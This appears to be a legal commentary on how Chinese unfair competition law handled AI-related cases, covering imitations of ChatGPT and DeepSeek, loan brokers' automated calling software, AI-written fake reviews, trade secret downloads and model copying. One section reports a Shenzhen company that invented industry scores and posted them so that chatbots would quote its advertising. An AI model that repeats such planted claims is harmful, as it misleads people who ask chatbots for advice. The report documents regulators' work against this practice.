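The case against Shangyun is weakest at the start, because Shangyun began only five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. How long a product has been on sale and in the news counts under Article 4, so Shangyun could have argued that the name had no influence in China during those first days. That argument is much weaker by late January, when imitations were spreading. SAMR does not say what evidence the bureau used or when it thought the name had become influential. Still, a company that names its product after ChatGPT to attract Chinese customers would struggle to argue that those customers don't know the name.

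OpenAI's absence from China could have made the case harder if the bureau had relied on the rule for company names. CMS notes that Article 9 of the interpretation protects a foreign company's name when it is in commercial use in China. The catch-all item does not require commercial use there.

The law could apply to Shangyun even though OpenAI was not competing for these customers and may have lost no business. Article 2 of the 2019 law covers harm to consumers as well as to other businesses, and SAMR's comments on the case mention both. The courts have also broadened who counts as a competitor. Gu and colleagues cite a 2021 case in which the Supreme People's Court held that the parties did not need to be in competition. They read the 2022 interpretation as still requiring some relationship between the parties, though possible competition for business is enough.

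### What this adds to trademark law

Trademark law mainly protects registered marks. It can also protect a mark not registered in China, but the conditions are stricter. Under the Supreme People's Court's interpretation on trademark disputes, the mark must be "well known", a higher standard than "a certain influence". The imitator must also have used it as a trademark on the same or similar goods in a way likely to confuse. If these conditions are met, the imitator has to stop. The interpretation does not mention damages for this situation, but a business that sues over confusion under the unfair competition law can claim them.

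The confusion rule also covers things companies seldom register, such as web page layouts, and a bureau can act without waiting for the owner to sue. SAMR's summaries do not mention a registered trademark in any of the three cases, and the rules the bureaus applied did not require one.

On 24 February 2025, at about the time the fake DeepSeek websites appeared, the China National Intellectual Property Administration announced that it had refused 63 applications to register DeepSeek's name or whale logo as a trademark. *China's Proactive Measures in Combating Malicious Trademark Registrations* (He and Yuan, 2025) traced 54 of them to one company, Shenzhen Fubeijian Synthetic Biotechnology. The health food company was founded in April 2024 and filed 316 trademark applications in its first ten months, covering every class of goods and services except firearms and ammunition.

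The second most active applicant, Suzhou Pifan Intelligent Technology, applied for DeepSeek's name in five classes. It had applied for "ChatGPT" in the same five classes in 2023.

The office did not publish its legal grounds. He and Yuan think it probably relied on Article 4 of the Trademark Law, which bars bad-faith applications by people who do not intend to use the mark. They also say DeepSeek's reputation was the main basis for the decision. These explanations are compatible but different. A health food company's application for 44 classes looks like bad faith whatever the name, while Suzhou Pifan's filings look suspicious mainly because it kept choosing famous AI brands.

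The refusals kept these applicants from owning DeepSeek's name as a trademark, but did not stop anyone from putting the name on a website. Aolande and Boheng could mislead customers without applying to register anything, so the bureaus needed the confusion rule to deal with them. An applicant who files for a trademark but never sells anything has no customers to confuse.

### How to name another company's model truthfully

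A seller accused of confusion might argue that it only named the model its product used. The 2019 law has no separate exception for this, so the seller would have to argue that nobody was likely to be misled. That is a good defence if the whole presentation makes clear who is selling the product and what connection, if any, the model's developer has to it.

The law firm Kangxin recommends a prominent notice stating that the product uses OpenAI's API, which company operates it, and that it is not an official OpenAI product. The firm also advises developers to choose their own brand and logo, and to avoid names that add a word to "ChatGPT" and labels such as "official version" or "localised version". This advice is cautious, and a seller who didn't follow one part of it would not necessarily break the law.

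Suppose an invented company called Lantern Software sells a program that installs DeepSeek's R1 model on a home computer. It could lawfully use this description, under its own logo and on a page of its own design:

> Lantern Installer puts a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on your computer. Lantern Software makes the installer and has no connection with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models are free to download. You pay 30 yuan for the installer and a month of support.

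The first three elements are present, because DeepSeek's name is influential and Lantern uses the identical name without permission. The fourth is missing, because a buyer learns who made the installer, what the money is for and where the model came from.

Now suppose Lantern sells the same program under DeepSeek's whale logo, on a page with DeepSeek's layout:

> DeepSeek Local Deployment, official desktop edition. Get DeepSeek on your own computer today for 30 yuan.

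The program does install a real DeepSeek model, but the word "official" is false, and the logo and layout add to the false impression. Removing "official" would probably not be enough, since SAMR does not report that Aolande or Boheng used the word. A disclaimer in small print at the bottom of the page would also be a poor remedy, because many customers would pay before reaching it.

A harder case would be a page with Lantern's own logo and design that called the product "DeepSeek Local Deployment Tool". The name describes what the software does, but readers could also take it as the name of a DeepSeek product. The February cases do not settle this question because both companies had copied more than the name. Lantern would be safer putting its own name first.

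Truthful reference also includes reviews and comparisons. Kangxin observe that Aolande had not offered a truthful evaluation or comparison of DeepSeek, which suggests they would have viewed a truthful one differently. However, being honest about the source does not excuse other false claims. If Lantern sold a small model as the full R1, customers would know they were buying from Lantern, but it would still be false advertising.

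### Buying a rival's name as a search keyword

Search engines let advertisers choose the keywords that trigger their advertisements, so a company can pay to appear when someone searches for a rival. Under both the Interim Provisions and the 2025 law, using another business's influential sign as a keyword counts as confusion only if it is likely to mislead people about the source of a product or a connection between businesses.

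Lawyers distinguish visible from invisible use of a rival's name in search advertising. In visible use, the name appears in the advertisement, for example in the title of the link. Even before the 2025 law, courts generally agreed that this could count as confusion. In invisible use, the advertiser enters the name in the search engine's settings, but the person searching sees only the advertiser's own brand. Some courts found nothing unfair in that, because the advertisement did not confuse anyone or take away their choice.

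The Supreme People's Court took a stricter view in 2022. According to *A Commentary on the Third Amendment to China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (Xu, 2025), the court held that invisible use harmed the rival's competitive interests and made searching take more effort for consumers. The court based its decision on Article 2, the law's general requirement of good faith and business ethics, so it did not need to find confusion.

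Xu expects the 2025 wording to exclude most invisible use from Article 7, the confusion article. AFD China put more weight on the new text's lack of a distinction between visible and invisible use, so a hidden keyword can still be unlawful if the results page as a whole misleads people. Both interpret Article 7 as requiring confusion, and they differ mainly on how often a hidden keyword will cause it. It is unsettled whether courts will continue to apply Article 2 to hidden keywords that don't cause confusion.

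Neither version of the law sets a fine for breaching Article 2 alone. If someone buys a rival's name as a hidden keyword, the rival may therefore be able to win in court even where a bureau could not fine the buyer for confusion.

Although Aolande had paid for search placement, the Chaoyang bureau did not cite the keyword paragraph of the Interim Provisions. The bureau could establish confusion from the page itself, and the advertisement brought more people to that page. If Aolande had bought the word "DeepSeek" to advertise a chatbot under its own name and logo, the case for finding confusion would have been much weaker.

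### How the 2025 law would classify the three cases

Article 7, item 3 of the 2025 law adds "new media account name, application name or icon" to domain names, website names and web pages, as translated in National Law Review's *China’s National People’s Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). Separate paragraphs of Article 7 cover search keywords and helping others to cause confusion. Xu points out that courts had often protected the newly listed signs by reading the old categories broadly, so the change mainly adds certainty.

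Shangyun's case would probably move from the catch-all item to item 3, which now lists account names and app icons. But item 3 protects the account names and icons of the business being imitated, and the published facts do not show that Shangyun copied an OpenAI account. Shangyun's profile picture would be easier to classify today because ChatGPT now has a phone app with its own icon. Item 1 would cover ChatGPT as the name of a service, and the catch-all item remains available.

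Aolande's use of DeepSeek's name and logo would fit item 3 more clearly than before, because the bureau could treat them as the name and icon of an app. If Aolande had also bought "DeepSeek" as a keyword and the results had misled people, the new keyword paragraph would apply.

Boheng's case would hardly change. Item 3 already covered its copied web page, and the law itself would now provide a clearer basis for treating its imitation of DeepSeek's icons as unlawful.

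The paragraph on helping others could cover people whom the February decisions left out, such as a web designer who knowingly built a fake DeepSeek site for a client. It might also cover the developer of the software that Aolande promoted, but only if the developer had contributed to the misleading presentation, and SAMR does not suggest that it had. AFD China think that a search platform could also be liable if its algorithms actively offered infringing keywords to advertisers or if it failed to filter obvious ones.

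It is less clear what a helper has to know. Article 15 of the court's 2022 interpretation makes helpers jointly liable in a civil case if they intentionally provide things such as storage, printing or business premises. The new paragraph mentions neither intention nor particular kinds of help. Xu thinks this gives courts and regulators more flexibility. It also leaves web hosts and payment companies unsure how closely they have to check their customers.

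## Responsibility for supplying AI tools used in false advertising

Shanghai Qiaopin Network Information Technology supplied automated calling software to loan brokers, who used it to pose as banks. Brokers usually charge borrowers for finding a lender, so people are more likely to listen to a call that seems to come from a bank or offers free help. The Shanghai bureau fined Qiaopin 200,000 yuan for its part in the brokers' advertising.

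The software, "Douxing Intelligent", phoned people automatically, followed preset scripts and analysed the conversations to identify likely customers, according to SAMR's summary in National Law Review. Qiaopin sold it and kept it running. The bureau found that Qiaopin knew several clients were not banks, had no connection with any bank and did not process loans for free. Qiaopin still helped them make calls that claimed otherwise.

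The finding against Qiaopin was that it assisted false advertising, as Digital Policy Alert's *China* correctly reports. SAMR does not say who wrote the software, and the brokers were the ones advertising loans, so it would be wrong to call Qiaopin the developer or operator of a scam tool. Press coverage such as SIA's blurs this difference by presenting the February penalties as action against companies defrauding users. Kangxin Partners go further and call Qiaopin a "conspirator".

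### How automated sales calls work

SAMR mentions the dialling, the script templates and the analysis of calls, but not how the software handled each one. Systems of this kind generally work as follows:

1. The client uploads a list of phone numbers and chooses or writes a script. The script works like a flow chart, with an opening line, the replies people are likely to give and an answer to each.
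2. The software dials the numbers, often many at once, and plays the opening line in a recorded or synthetic voice when someone picks up.
3. Speech recognition turns the person's reply into text. The software matches the text to one of the expected replies, so "How much can I borrow?" leads to a different answer from "I'm busy".
4. After the call, the software scores the person as a possible customer, using signs of interest such as questions or the length of the conversation.
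5. A human salesperson phones the people with the highest scores.

The false statements in Qiaopin's case were in the scripts. A dental clinic could use the same kind of software to remind patients of appointments without misleading anyone.

Sixth Tone's *Authorities Target Loan Agencies Over AI-Driven Phone Harassment* describes an investigation of this business in Shanghai by the state broadcaster CCTV, which interviewed officials from the Shanghai bureau. One loan agency had bought the personal details of nearly 40,000 people for 2,888 yuan, or about 0.07 yuan each. An official said that 3,471 calls could cost as little as 37.30 yuan, or about 0.01 yuan each. At those prices, a broker could make money even if almost everyone hung up.

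The system in the CCTV report ranked people from A to F. An 80-year-old man with hearing problems reached the top rank after ten conversations of about a minute each, which suggests that the ranking depended more on staying on the line than on needing a loan. The supplier had sold the system to more than 1,200 accounts nationwide, only about 30 of them belonging to loan agencies in Shanghai. The report does not name Qiaopin, so these figures may describe another company's product. The developer told the authorities that it only provided technical infrastructure.

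### What counts as helping

In the National People's Congress's English text, Article 8, paragraph 2 of the 2019 law bans helping with false advertising "by organizing a false transaction or by any other means". A false transaction is typically a fake order that makes an online shop look busier than it is. "Any other means" is broad enough to include calling software.

The bureau therefore had to show that the brokers had made a false or misleading claim and that Qiaopin had helped them. The brokers had made two false claims, one about who was calling and one about the price. The first also looks like confusion, because the brokers invented a connection with a bank. But the 2019 law had no separate rule against helping others to cause confusion, so the assistance rule for false advertising was the more obvious choice.

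SAMR says Qiaopin helped clients make calls with the misleading templates, but doesn't say who wrote them. Kangxin Partners go further than SAMR and describe Qiaopin as supplying "customized script templates". If Qiaopin wrote the line about being a bank, it invented the deception. Its part was smaller if a broker wrote the line and Qiaopin only set up the calls, though that could still count as help. Qiaopin also maintained the software, so its involvement probably continued after the sale.

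### Whether the supplier has to know

Paragraph 2 does not mention knowledge, whereas Article 9 of the same law makes third parties liable for using stolen trade secrets if they knew or should have known about the theft. A strict reader could conclude that the legislature left knowledge out of the assistance rule on purpose. But "help" ordinarily suggests some awareness of what the other person is doing. In that sense, a phone company does not help someone lie just by connecting the call.

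This disagreement matters less than it seems, because Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law exempts a party from penalties if it can prove it was not at fault, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. A supplier that knew nothing of the false advertising can therefore avoid a penalty if it has evidence of this.

Qiaopin's case does not test any of this because the bureau found that the company actually knew. SAMR does not publish the evidence for that finding. Kangxin suggests that, in general, a bureau might infer knowledge if a supplier helps set up a small broker's script that claims to offer official loans directly from a large bank, because the supplier could hardly say it was unaware. The firm also thinks suppliers should check clients more carefully in finance and medicine than in other industries. That view is reasonable, but it would extend responsibility to suppliers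 who only should have known, which goes further than the published finding against Qiaopin.

### When the neutral-tool defence works

A supplier in Qiaopin's position might argue that its software is neutral because it plays whatever script the client provides. For most business software, this is a good argument. If sellers of calling software were liable for every client's script, nobody could safely sell it.

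The defence should succeed if the supplier sold a general product, did not know about the false claims and had no part in writing or setting them up. For example, a licensed broker might show its supplier a truthful script and later change it without the supplier seeing the new version. A bureau would have little reason to fine the supplier if it stopped serving the broker when the first complaint arrived, but a supplier that read the complaint and kept the calls running would be in much the same position as Qiaopin.

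Kangxin recommends that suppliers check the licences of clients in sensitive industries, filter scripts for words used to impersonate official bodies, and prohibit illegal use in their contracts. These precautions would help a supplier prove it was not at fault. A contract clause offers little protection, though, once the supplier knows the client is breaking it.

In cases that Chinese authorities published in September 2026, a court and a local bureau held the user of an AI tool responsible. In the court case, a software company used AI to mass-produce articles about a rival's stock-management program and posted them on its own website with links to its own product, so that people searching for the rival would find them. 第一财经's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026) reported that a court in Wuxi ordered the company to pay damages. The Supreme People's Court, 最高人民法院 (2026), which published the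 case, said the Wuxi court relied on the law's general clause. Neither account mentions any liability for the AI's developer.

Sellers who use AI tools are also liable for false advertising. A seller in Beijing's Changping District had an AI-generated presenter claim in a livestream that an ordinary food could help improve immunity. The district bureau fined the seller 5,000 yuan, and the Xinhua report on the release by SAMR (国家市场监督管理总局) said the case made clear that using a virtual presenter does not exempt a seller from liability for false advertising. The same release included a case against a household goods shop in Jiangyin for helping others to advertise falsely, so the rule against such assistance also applies to businesses outside the technology sector.

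### Two other cases about AI-generated promotion

In a Hangzhou case over fake product recommendations and a Shenzhen case over fake rankings, the suppliers were more directly involved in the false statements than a seller of general software would be. The Hangzhou courts ruled before SAMR published its February notice, but the case became widely known only in June 2026.

| | Qiaopin | Hangzhou writing tool | Shenzhen chatbot rankings |
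|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The caller was a bank, or processed loans for free | The writer had personally tried a product or visited a place | Invented industry scores and rankings |
| Audience | People who answered the phone | Readers of a social media platform | AI models, and through them people who ask chatbots for advice |
| Supplier's part | Sold and maintained the software, and knowingly helped with the calls | Built and promoted a tool that wrote the posts, which users then published | Invented the scores and posted them itself |
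| Result | Fine of 200,000 yuan | Damages of 100,000 yuan | Fine of 50,000 yuan |

### The Hangzhou writing tool

On Chinese social media, a "grass-planting note" is a post that makes others want to buy something. *当“种草笔记”由AI生成，还能信吗* (刘 and 邹, 2026), a China Youth Daily story, describes a tool that wrote such posts for one well-known platform. The tool was available as a website, a phone app and a WeChat mini-program, with separate modules for recommendations, travel guides and titles. Users entered a product's name and main features, clicked "one-click creation", and within seconds received several hundred words that sounded like a real customer.

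According to LeiTech's *AI-generated fake endorsements are highly deceptive!*, two companies ran the tool together and sold different levels of membership. The platform's operator sued them, arguing that people and merchants came to the platform for genuine experiences and that mass-produced fake ones damaged its main competitive advantage.

The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for the platform in February 2025, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision that August. LeiTech dates the appeal ruling to August 2024, which would be before the original judgment. The courts ordered the companies to stop and to pay the platform 100,000 yuan in damages, which the headline of OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* wrongly describes as a fine.

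On appeal, the companies argued that their technology was neutral and that users determined the text through their instructions and chose what to do with it. Zhang Zongbin, then a judge's assistant at the appeal court, told 刘 and 邹 that this argument failed because the tool targeted a single platform in its module names, functions and advertising, whereas a general writing tool follows instructions without targeting any platform. The court also considered that the tool encouraged users to produce accounts of experiences they had not had, and that the companies made money from it. It concluded that the companies had not taken the reasonable care expected of a generative AI provider.

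How little information the tool required counts more heavily against the companies than its focus on a single platform. When a user entered only a product's name and features, any personal experience in the post had to be made up. The focus on one platform is not quite convincing by itself, because someone who has eaten at a restaurant might honestly want help writing in the style of a particular website.

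Xie Yongjiang, an internet law professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, similarly told 刘 and 邹 that neutrality usually protects general tools with no obvious intended use, but that it cannot protect a provider that designs a product for one platform, encourages users to post false content and does so for profit.

The Hangzhou judgment offers limited guidance on Article 8 because the court decided a civil claim about harm to a platform's business. The published reasons do not include a finding that the companies knew of any particular false post. The way they designed and marketed the tool was enough to show its purpose. In Qiaopin's case, by contrast, the bureau relied on what the supplier knew about specific clients. The 2025 law adds false reviews to the examples of prohibited help, which would make it easier for a bureau to use the assistance rule against a similar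 tool if businesses used it to advertise.

A court in Guangzhou took a similar approach in a case unrelated to advertising. An electronics company sold food delivery couriers a device that refreshed a platform's app and grabbed orders faster than a person could. Its tutorial videos showed couriers how to connect the device to that particular app. According to 第一财经, the court ordered the company to pay the platform's operators 3 million yuan. Here too, the supplier had explained the improper use to its customers, which made it difficult to shift responsibility to them.

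The Hangzhou ruling will probably do little to reduce the number of fake recommendations. 荔枝新闻's *开发AI写笔记软件被判赔10万 虚假种草笔记实为广告却无标识* (2026) found people selling them for between 10 yuan and tens of thousands, depending on how many followers the account had. The sellers never visited the business. They pasted in text and pictures that the merchant provided, and most of the posts had no advertising label. AI only makes the writing faster. One operator of several restaurant review accounts told 刘 and 邹 that an AI tool turned merchants' information into a full review, including flavours, atmosphere and personal feelings. A general chatbot can do this too, and its provider would be much harder to hold liable under the Hangzhou court's reasoning.

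### The Shenzhen chatbot rankings

The Shenzhen company worked in generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting chatbots to mention a client. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a GEO company studies which sources and writing styles they tend to quote, then publishes material to match. GEO can be honest, for example if a manufacturer publishes accurate specifications in a form that a chatbot can easily find.

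IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) relayed on 10 October the Shenzhen market regulation bureau's reasons for fining a GEO service provider 50,000 yuan. The company had used a "GEO analysis system" to test what content AI models tended to quote, then invented industry scores and posted them on several social media platforms to make its advertising more likely to appear in chatbots' answers. The bureau found that this was false advertising under Article 9 of the 2025 law and Article 8 of the Interim Provisions.

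IT之家 does not say whose products the scores favoured or whether any chatbot repeated them. Neither point would excuse the company, because it made up the scores and published them. It was responsible for its own false statements, so a bureau did not need the assistance rule and the company could not use the neutral-tool defence. Testing what chatbots tend to quote seems much less objectionable, and it would be odd to treat that alone as false advertising.

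Beijing's Chaoyang bureau, which had also fined Aolande, imposed the same fine on another GEO company, Baifu, in June 2026. 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026) reported that Baifu had claimed a score of 99.6, a market share of 49% and a renewal rate of 99%. The company had adapted these figures from competitors' publicity and spread them through media agencies to improve its position in AI search results. Its office also displayed six honorary plaques, such as "China's most influential GEO brand", which it had bought for a total of 2,400 yuan. Businesses looking for a GEO supplier were the most likely to believe these claims, and the 2025 law expressly covers advertising that misleads businesses as well as consumers.

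The bureau also examined Baifu's work for its clients. Baifu used the general-purpose chatbots Doubao and Yuanbao to turn clients' material into articles, then paid agencies to publish them around the web. Its contracts promised clients a place among the top three or five results. Baifu did not check whether the articles were true and could not show where their data came from. The report does not mention any action against the chatbots' providers.

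In its apology, Baifu said the case involved only its own publicity and had not harmed any client. The reported false claims were mostly about Baifu itself. But a GEO company that never checks its clients' claims could easily spread a false one without knowing it. Neither this penalty nor Qiaopin's settles whether that would count as helping with false advertising.

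## An engineer's download and the protection of AI code as a trade secret

In the fourth February case, an engineer named Min copied his employer's code at home. The case involved no customers or advertising. The Hangzhou bureau fined Min 360,000 yuan, within the ordinary range of 100,000 to 1 million yuan.

Min developed AI and big data products at a computing company, which SAMR did not name, and had signed a confidentiality agreement. On 21 August 2024, according to SAMR's summary in National Law Review, he used his work key to log in to the company's test server from his own desktop computer. He downloaded 15.88 GB of files without authorisation. The files contained complete big data code, including the company's data algorithms.

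The summary describes an insider who logged in with his own key but had no permission to take the files home. SAMR's commentary mentions "technological means", but the summary does not say that he broke a password or exploited a flaw in the server, so it would be misleading to call this hacking.

The summary does not report that Min sold the code, showed it to anyone or used it in another product. It also leaves out why he wanted the code and how the company found out.

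### Why the files counted as a trade secret

The table lists each part of the legal definition with the facts that probably met it. The explanations in the middle column come mainly from the 2026 trade secret rules of SAMR (国家市场监督管理总局). Those rules came too late to apply to Min, but the definition they explain has hardly changed since the 2019 law.

| Requirement | What it means | Facts in Min's case |
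|---|---|---|
| Commercial information | Technical information includes data, algorithms, programs and code | Big data code and algorithms |
| Not known to the public | People in the field do not generally know it and cannot easily obtain it | The files were on a company test server, and SAMR says they were later identified as trade secrets |
| Commercial value | It brings a real or potential benefit, such as shorter development time | SAMR called the algorithm a core competitive advantage |
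| Confidentiality measures | The holder takes reasonable steps suited to the information | Min had signed a confidentiality agreement and logged in with a work key |

SAMR gives the least detail about secrecy. It does not say who examined the files or how they decided the contents were not public. An engineer in Min's position could point out that AI software usually includes a lot of open-source code. Some of the 15.88 GB may well have been public.

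That might not have helped him. Under SAMR's 2026 rules, public information can count as secret if someone reworks it into something new that others in the field do not know. Unfinished work and failed experiments can also have commercial value, so it would not matter if the code on the test server was not ready for release.

Chinese courts had already taken a similar view of algorithms. In *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, a review for the law firm Han Kun, 吴 and 郑 (2026) describe a Shenzhen case about an algorithm that recommended articles. The defendant argued that the algorithm consisted of published models. But the claimant had tested thousands of alternatives before choosing the models and deciding how to rank and weight them. The court held that this selection was a trade secret.

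The Supreme People's Court went further on 25 December 2025, in a case about software that recognises where a user's finger is pointing on a page. The claimant wanted protection for its training code and a database of nearly a million labelled images. Its chief technology officer had left and founded a competitor, which three of the claimant's core developers then joined. The competitor was supplying similar technology for a learning tablet within two months of its founding, whereas the claimant had needed 17 months.

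The competitor said it had built its product from open-source code. The court said the hard part was combining such code into an initial model and then training it on a large amount of data. Under Article 32 of the 2019 law, a trade secret claimant can shift the burden of proof to the defendant by presenting preliminary evidence of infringement and showing that the defendant had access to the secret and used substantially the same information. The competitor could not document its development process or show where its training data came from, so the court found it liable along with its founder and the other former employees.

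Min's case was simpler to prove in one respect, because the accusation was about the download itself and the bureau did not have to work out from a finished product whether somebody had copied the code.

### How the law reaches an employee

The bureau could fine Min, an employee, because the second paragraph of Article 9 extends the prohibition to people who are not in business, and Article 21, which sets the fines, also covers individuals.

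The confidentiality agreement helped to show that the company had protected its information and that Min knew he had to keep it confidential, but the bureau did not fine him for breach of contract. His employer could still sue him for any loss, although a loss might be hard to prove if the code never left his computer.

A company that received the code from Min could also have been liable if it knew, or should have known, that he had taken it unlawfully. SAMR does not mention any such company.

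### Why downloading was enough

Article 9 treats obtaining a secret and using it as separate infringements. The bureau relied on item 1, which covers obtaining, so it did not need to show that Min had disclosed or used the files. Item 2 covers disclosure and use.

The bureau did need to show that the means were improper. "Other improper means" in item 1 fits an insider who exceeds his permission, though SAMR does not say which of the listed means the bureau chose. SAMR's 2026 rules now specifically include downloading a trade secret, without authorisation or beyond its limits, to a device that the owner does not control, which closely matches what Min did.

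The limits of Min's permission were therefore crucial. If the company had allowed him to keep a copy at home, the download would not have been improper. He would then have infringed only under item 3, by disclosing or using the code in breach of his duty of confidentiality.

The Hangzhou bureau applied item 3 to another employee working on AI in May 2026. Sun, a senior algorithm expert, had led the development of a specialised AI review model. In June 2024, while still employed, he sent its prompt templates, review rules and data-labelling instructions to a company he had registered under his spouse's identity. China IP Law Update reports that this company used them to develop a similar model. The bureau fined Sun 350,000 yuan and is dealing with the company separately.

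Sun had legitimate access to the materials, so his offence was passing them on. The case also extends protection beyond code to prompts and review rules, which are mostly ordinary written instructions. Industry experts concluded that the combination of materials met the legal definition of a trade secret.

Criminal courts can also treat copying as unlawful acquisition. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Typical Intellectual Property Cases of People’s Courts* (2026) includes a Shanghai case in which a former department head recruited people from a chip company to develop similar chips. Employees browsed, downloaded, copied and took screenshots of confidential material for the new business. The court convicted 14 people and accepted a valuation that put a reasonable licence fee at more than 317 million yuan. Nothing published about Min describes a comparable organised effort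 to build a competing product.

There is good reason to prohibit the download itself, because a company that had to wait until a competitor used its code might find out too late or be unable to prove where the competitor's product came from. But the rule is broad enough to cover an engineer who copies files without permission to finish work over the weekend. Companies that let people work from home would do well to say clearly what employees may download.

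An order to stop can have a practical effect even when nobody has used the secret, because the 2026 rules allow it to require the infringer to return or destroy the copies. SAMR does not say whether the bureau required Min to do so.

### The comic-style model that a competitor copied

A model can also be valuable to its developer in ways that trade secret law does not easily protect. In a case between Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, and Yiruike, which ran the camera app B612, Beijing courts instead protected a model under the general clause in Article 2.

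On 15 June 2020, Douyin introduced an effect that turned users' photos and videos into comic-style images in real time. To train the model behind it, the company had paired artists' drawings with data from real people, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). Yiruike launched a "girl comic" effect on 4 August. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, claiming that Yiruike had copied the model's structure and parameters.

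A model's structure is the arrangement of its calculations, and its parameters are its weights. Two developers can independently choose the same published structure, but they are very unlikely to arrive at the same parameters if they train separately on different data.

The fullest account of the evidence is in *科技法治典型案例集* (2026), a casebook published by a Beijing Communist Party office, with an entry on this case from the city's High People's Court. Technical experts compared the two models and found close matches in:

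- their overall structure
- the data in their convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images
- the image resolution they used
- their activation functions, which determine how signals pass from one layer to the next

The comic images also looked alike, including in their flaws. This is useful evidence because a competitor might independently aim for the same attractive style but would have no reason to reproduce the same mistakes.

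Yiruike said an outside developer had created its effect independently, but Yiruike never produced adequate records of how the model was designed, trained or adjusted. The court concluded that Yiruike had very probably used Douyin's model directly, given its opportunity to obtain the model, the technical similarities and the missing records.

The Chaoyang District People's Court in Beijing awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court dismissed Yiruike's appeal on 31 March 2025. It held that Yiruike had avoided the expense of drawing training data and training a model, then used the result to compete for the same users.

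The Supreme People's Court published this dispute as a typical case in September 2025, and it drew new attention in April 2026. OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* describes a Beijing ruling about a comic-style effect. The launch dates and size of the claim in the casebook match those in China IP Law Update's translation of the 2025 case, so this is the same dispute. *Beijing intellectual property court highlights landmark cases to bolster tech innovation* (Cao, 2026) reports that the Beijing Intellectual Property Court presented a ruling on model structure and parameters among ten notable cases on 21 April 2026. That ruling is almost certainly this one too, so these reports should not be counted as separate judgments.

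### Why Douyin won under unfair competition law

Douyin had also claimed copyright infringement, but the courts protected the model only under Article 2. Copyright covers how someone expresses an idea, such as in a drawing or the text of a program. It is poorly suited to a set of numbers produced by training, however much the training cost.

The published accounts do not mention a trade secret claim. One possible reason is that real-time camera effects often run on the user's phone, so Douyin may have distributed the model inside its app. A competitor could then argue that it had reverse engineered a publicly available product, which SAMR's 2026 rules generally allow. This is only a guess, because the accounts do not explain how Yiruike obtained the model.

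Article 2 avoided these difficulties. Douyin had to show that it had a competitive interest worth protecting and that Yiruike had harmed it by acting against business ethics, but not that the model was secret or a creative work. However, such a broad test makes it harder for developers to know in advance what they may copy.

The High People's Court recognises this problem in its commentary and warns against stretching the general clause to cover every new technology. It says that similarities from public techniques or lawful improvements should remain legal. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) also called for caution in applying the clause to new kinds of competition. Douyin's victory therefore doesn't mean that a developer owns a visual effect or can stop others from training a model to produce something similar.

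### What remains protected after publication

Once a company publishes its model's weights, as DeepSeek did, those weights are no longer secret. DeepSeek could still have trade secrets in unpublished training code, data or experiments, but downloading the published weights would not infringe them.

In a Beijing case, a data company had collected 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech recordings, and another company offered 200 hours of them as a free download to attract users. The appeal court found that those 200 hours could not be a trade secret because the owner had already made them available on its own website. It still held the other company liable under Article 2 and upheld an award of 100,000 yuan plus 2,300 yuan in costs.

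The owner had published the recordings under an open-source licence, and the court considered whether the other company had followed it. A similar argument about model weights would depend heavily on their licence. A developer that lets everyone use its model commercially would have little basis for a claim against a competitor that does so, but might have one if the competitor ignores a condition of the licence.

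### Distillation without copying the weights

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to an existing model, records the answers and trains a new model to give similar ones. The new model learns its own parameters, and its developer may never see the original's.

This makes distillation different from what Yiruike did. The Beijing courts relied on the direct use of Douyin's structure and parameters, and comparing parameters would reveal much less if the second developer had trained a new model. The original model's owner could still argue that the second developer had saved time and money at the owner's expense. But the second developer would have done its own training, and the courts want to leave room for lawful improvements.

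A trade secret claim would also be difficult if the original model answers questions from the public, because the answers are not secret from the people who receive them, even if the model's weights are secret. A claim would be much stronger against someone who stole confidential training data or used an employee's login to reach an unreleased model, because the means of access would be improper.

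When the legislature passed the 2025 law, the commentary in National Law Review noted that the law gave no specific guidance on distillation or on where developers may get training data. Distillation may still be unlawful in some cases, because more general rules apply, including a new one on data in Article 13.

### Whether Article 13 could apply

The third paragraph of Article 13 prohibits a business from using improper means, such as fraud, coercion or getting around technical controls, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. The prohibition applies only if the conduct also harms the other business's legitimate interests and disrupts market competition. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law* stresses that improper means are not enough without demonstrable harm.

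Suppose a developer opens hundreds of accounts under false names to evade a chatbot's usage limits, then trains a competing model on its answers. Using false names could be fraud, and evading the limits could count as getting around technical controls. The case would be weaker if the developer paid for an ordinary API account and stayed within its limits, even if the contract prohibited training competing models. Breach of contract is not one of the listed examples, though the list is open-ended.

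The wording of Article 13 also leaves unclear whether the provider "holds" a chatbot's answers. A chatbot produces an answer only when someone asks, so the developer could argue that it received a service and did not take existing data. The provider might reply that it stores the answers or that they are a product of data it holds.

Greenberg Traurig suggest that a business could show harm by pointing to higher operating costs or to disruption from very frequent requests. They add that Chinese courts have found data collection unlawful when it served to "substantially replace" the original business. 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), also writing for Han Kun, apply a similar test to the collection of data for AI training. A distilled model that offers the same service to the same customers could meet this test, while one that a university uses for research probably would not.

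Article 13 looks like a better fit for copied parameters, which are numbers stored in a file. If a competitor broke the encryption on an app to extract its model, the owner could argue that the competitor had obtained data by defeating a technical control. A bureau could then fine the competitor under Article 29 of the 2025 law, which it could not do for a breach of Article 2 alone.

The new rule would not have made much difference to Min's case, even if it had been in force in 2024. Article 13 applies only to businesses, while the article on trade secrets has a paragraph extending it to other people. If an employee downloads data that is valuable but not secret, the employer may have to rely on the employment contract instead.

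## How the fines were set and how much they could deter

The Hangzhou bureau fined Min 360,000 yuan for copying code, 72 times what the Chaoyang bureau fined Aolande for promoting software under DeepSeek's name. Part of the gap is because the 2019 law set minimum fines for trade secret infringement and false advertising but not for confusion. Each bureau chose the amount within the law's limits.

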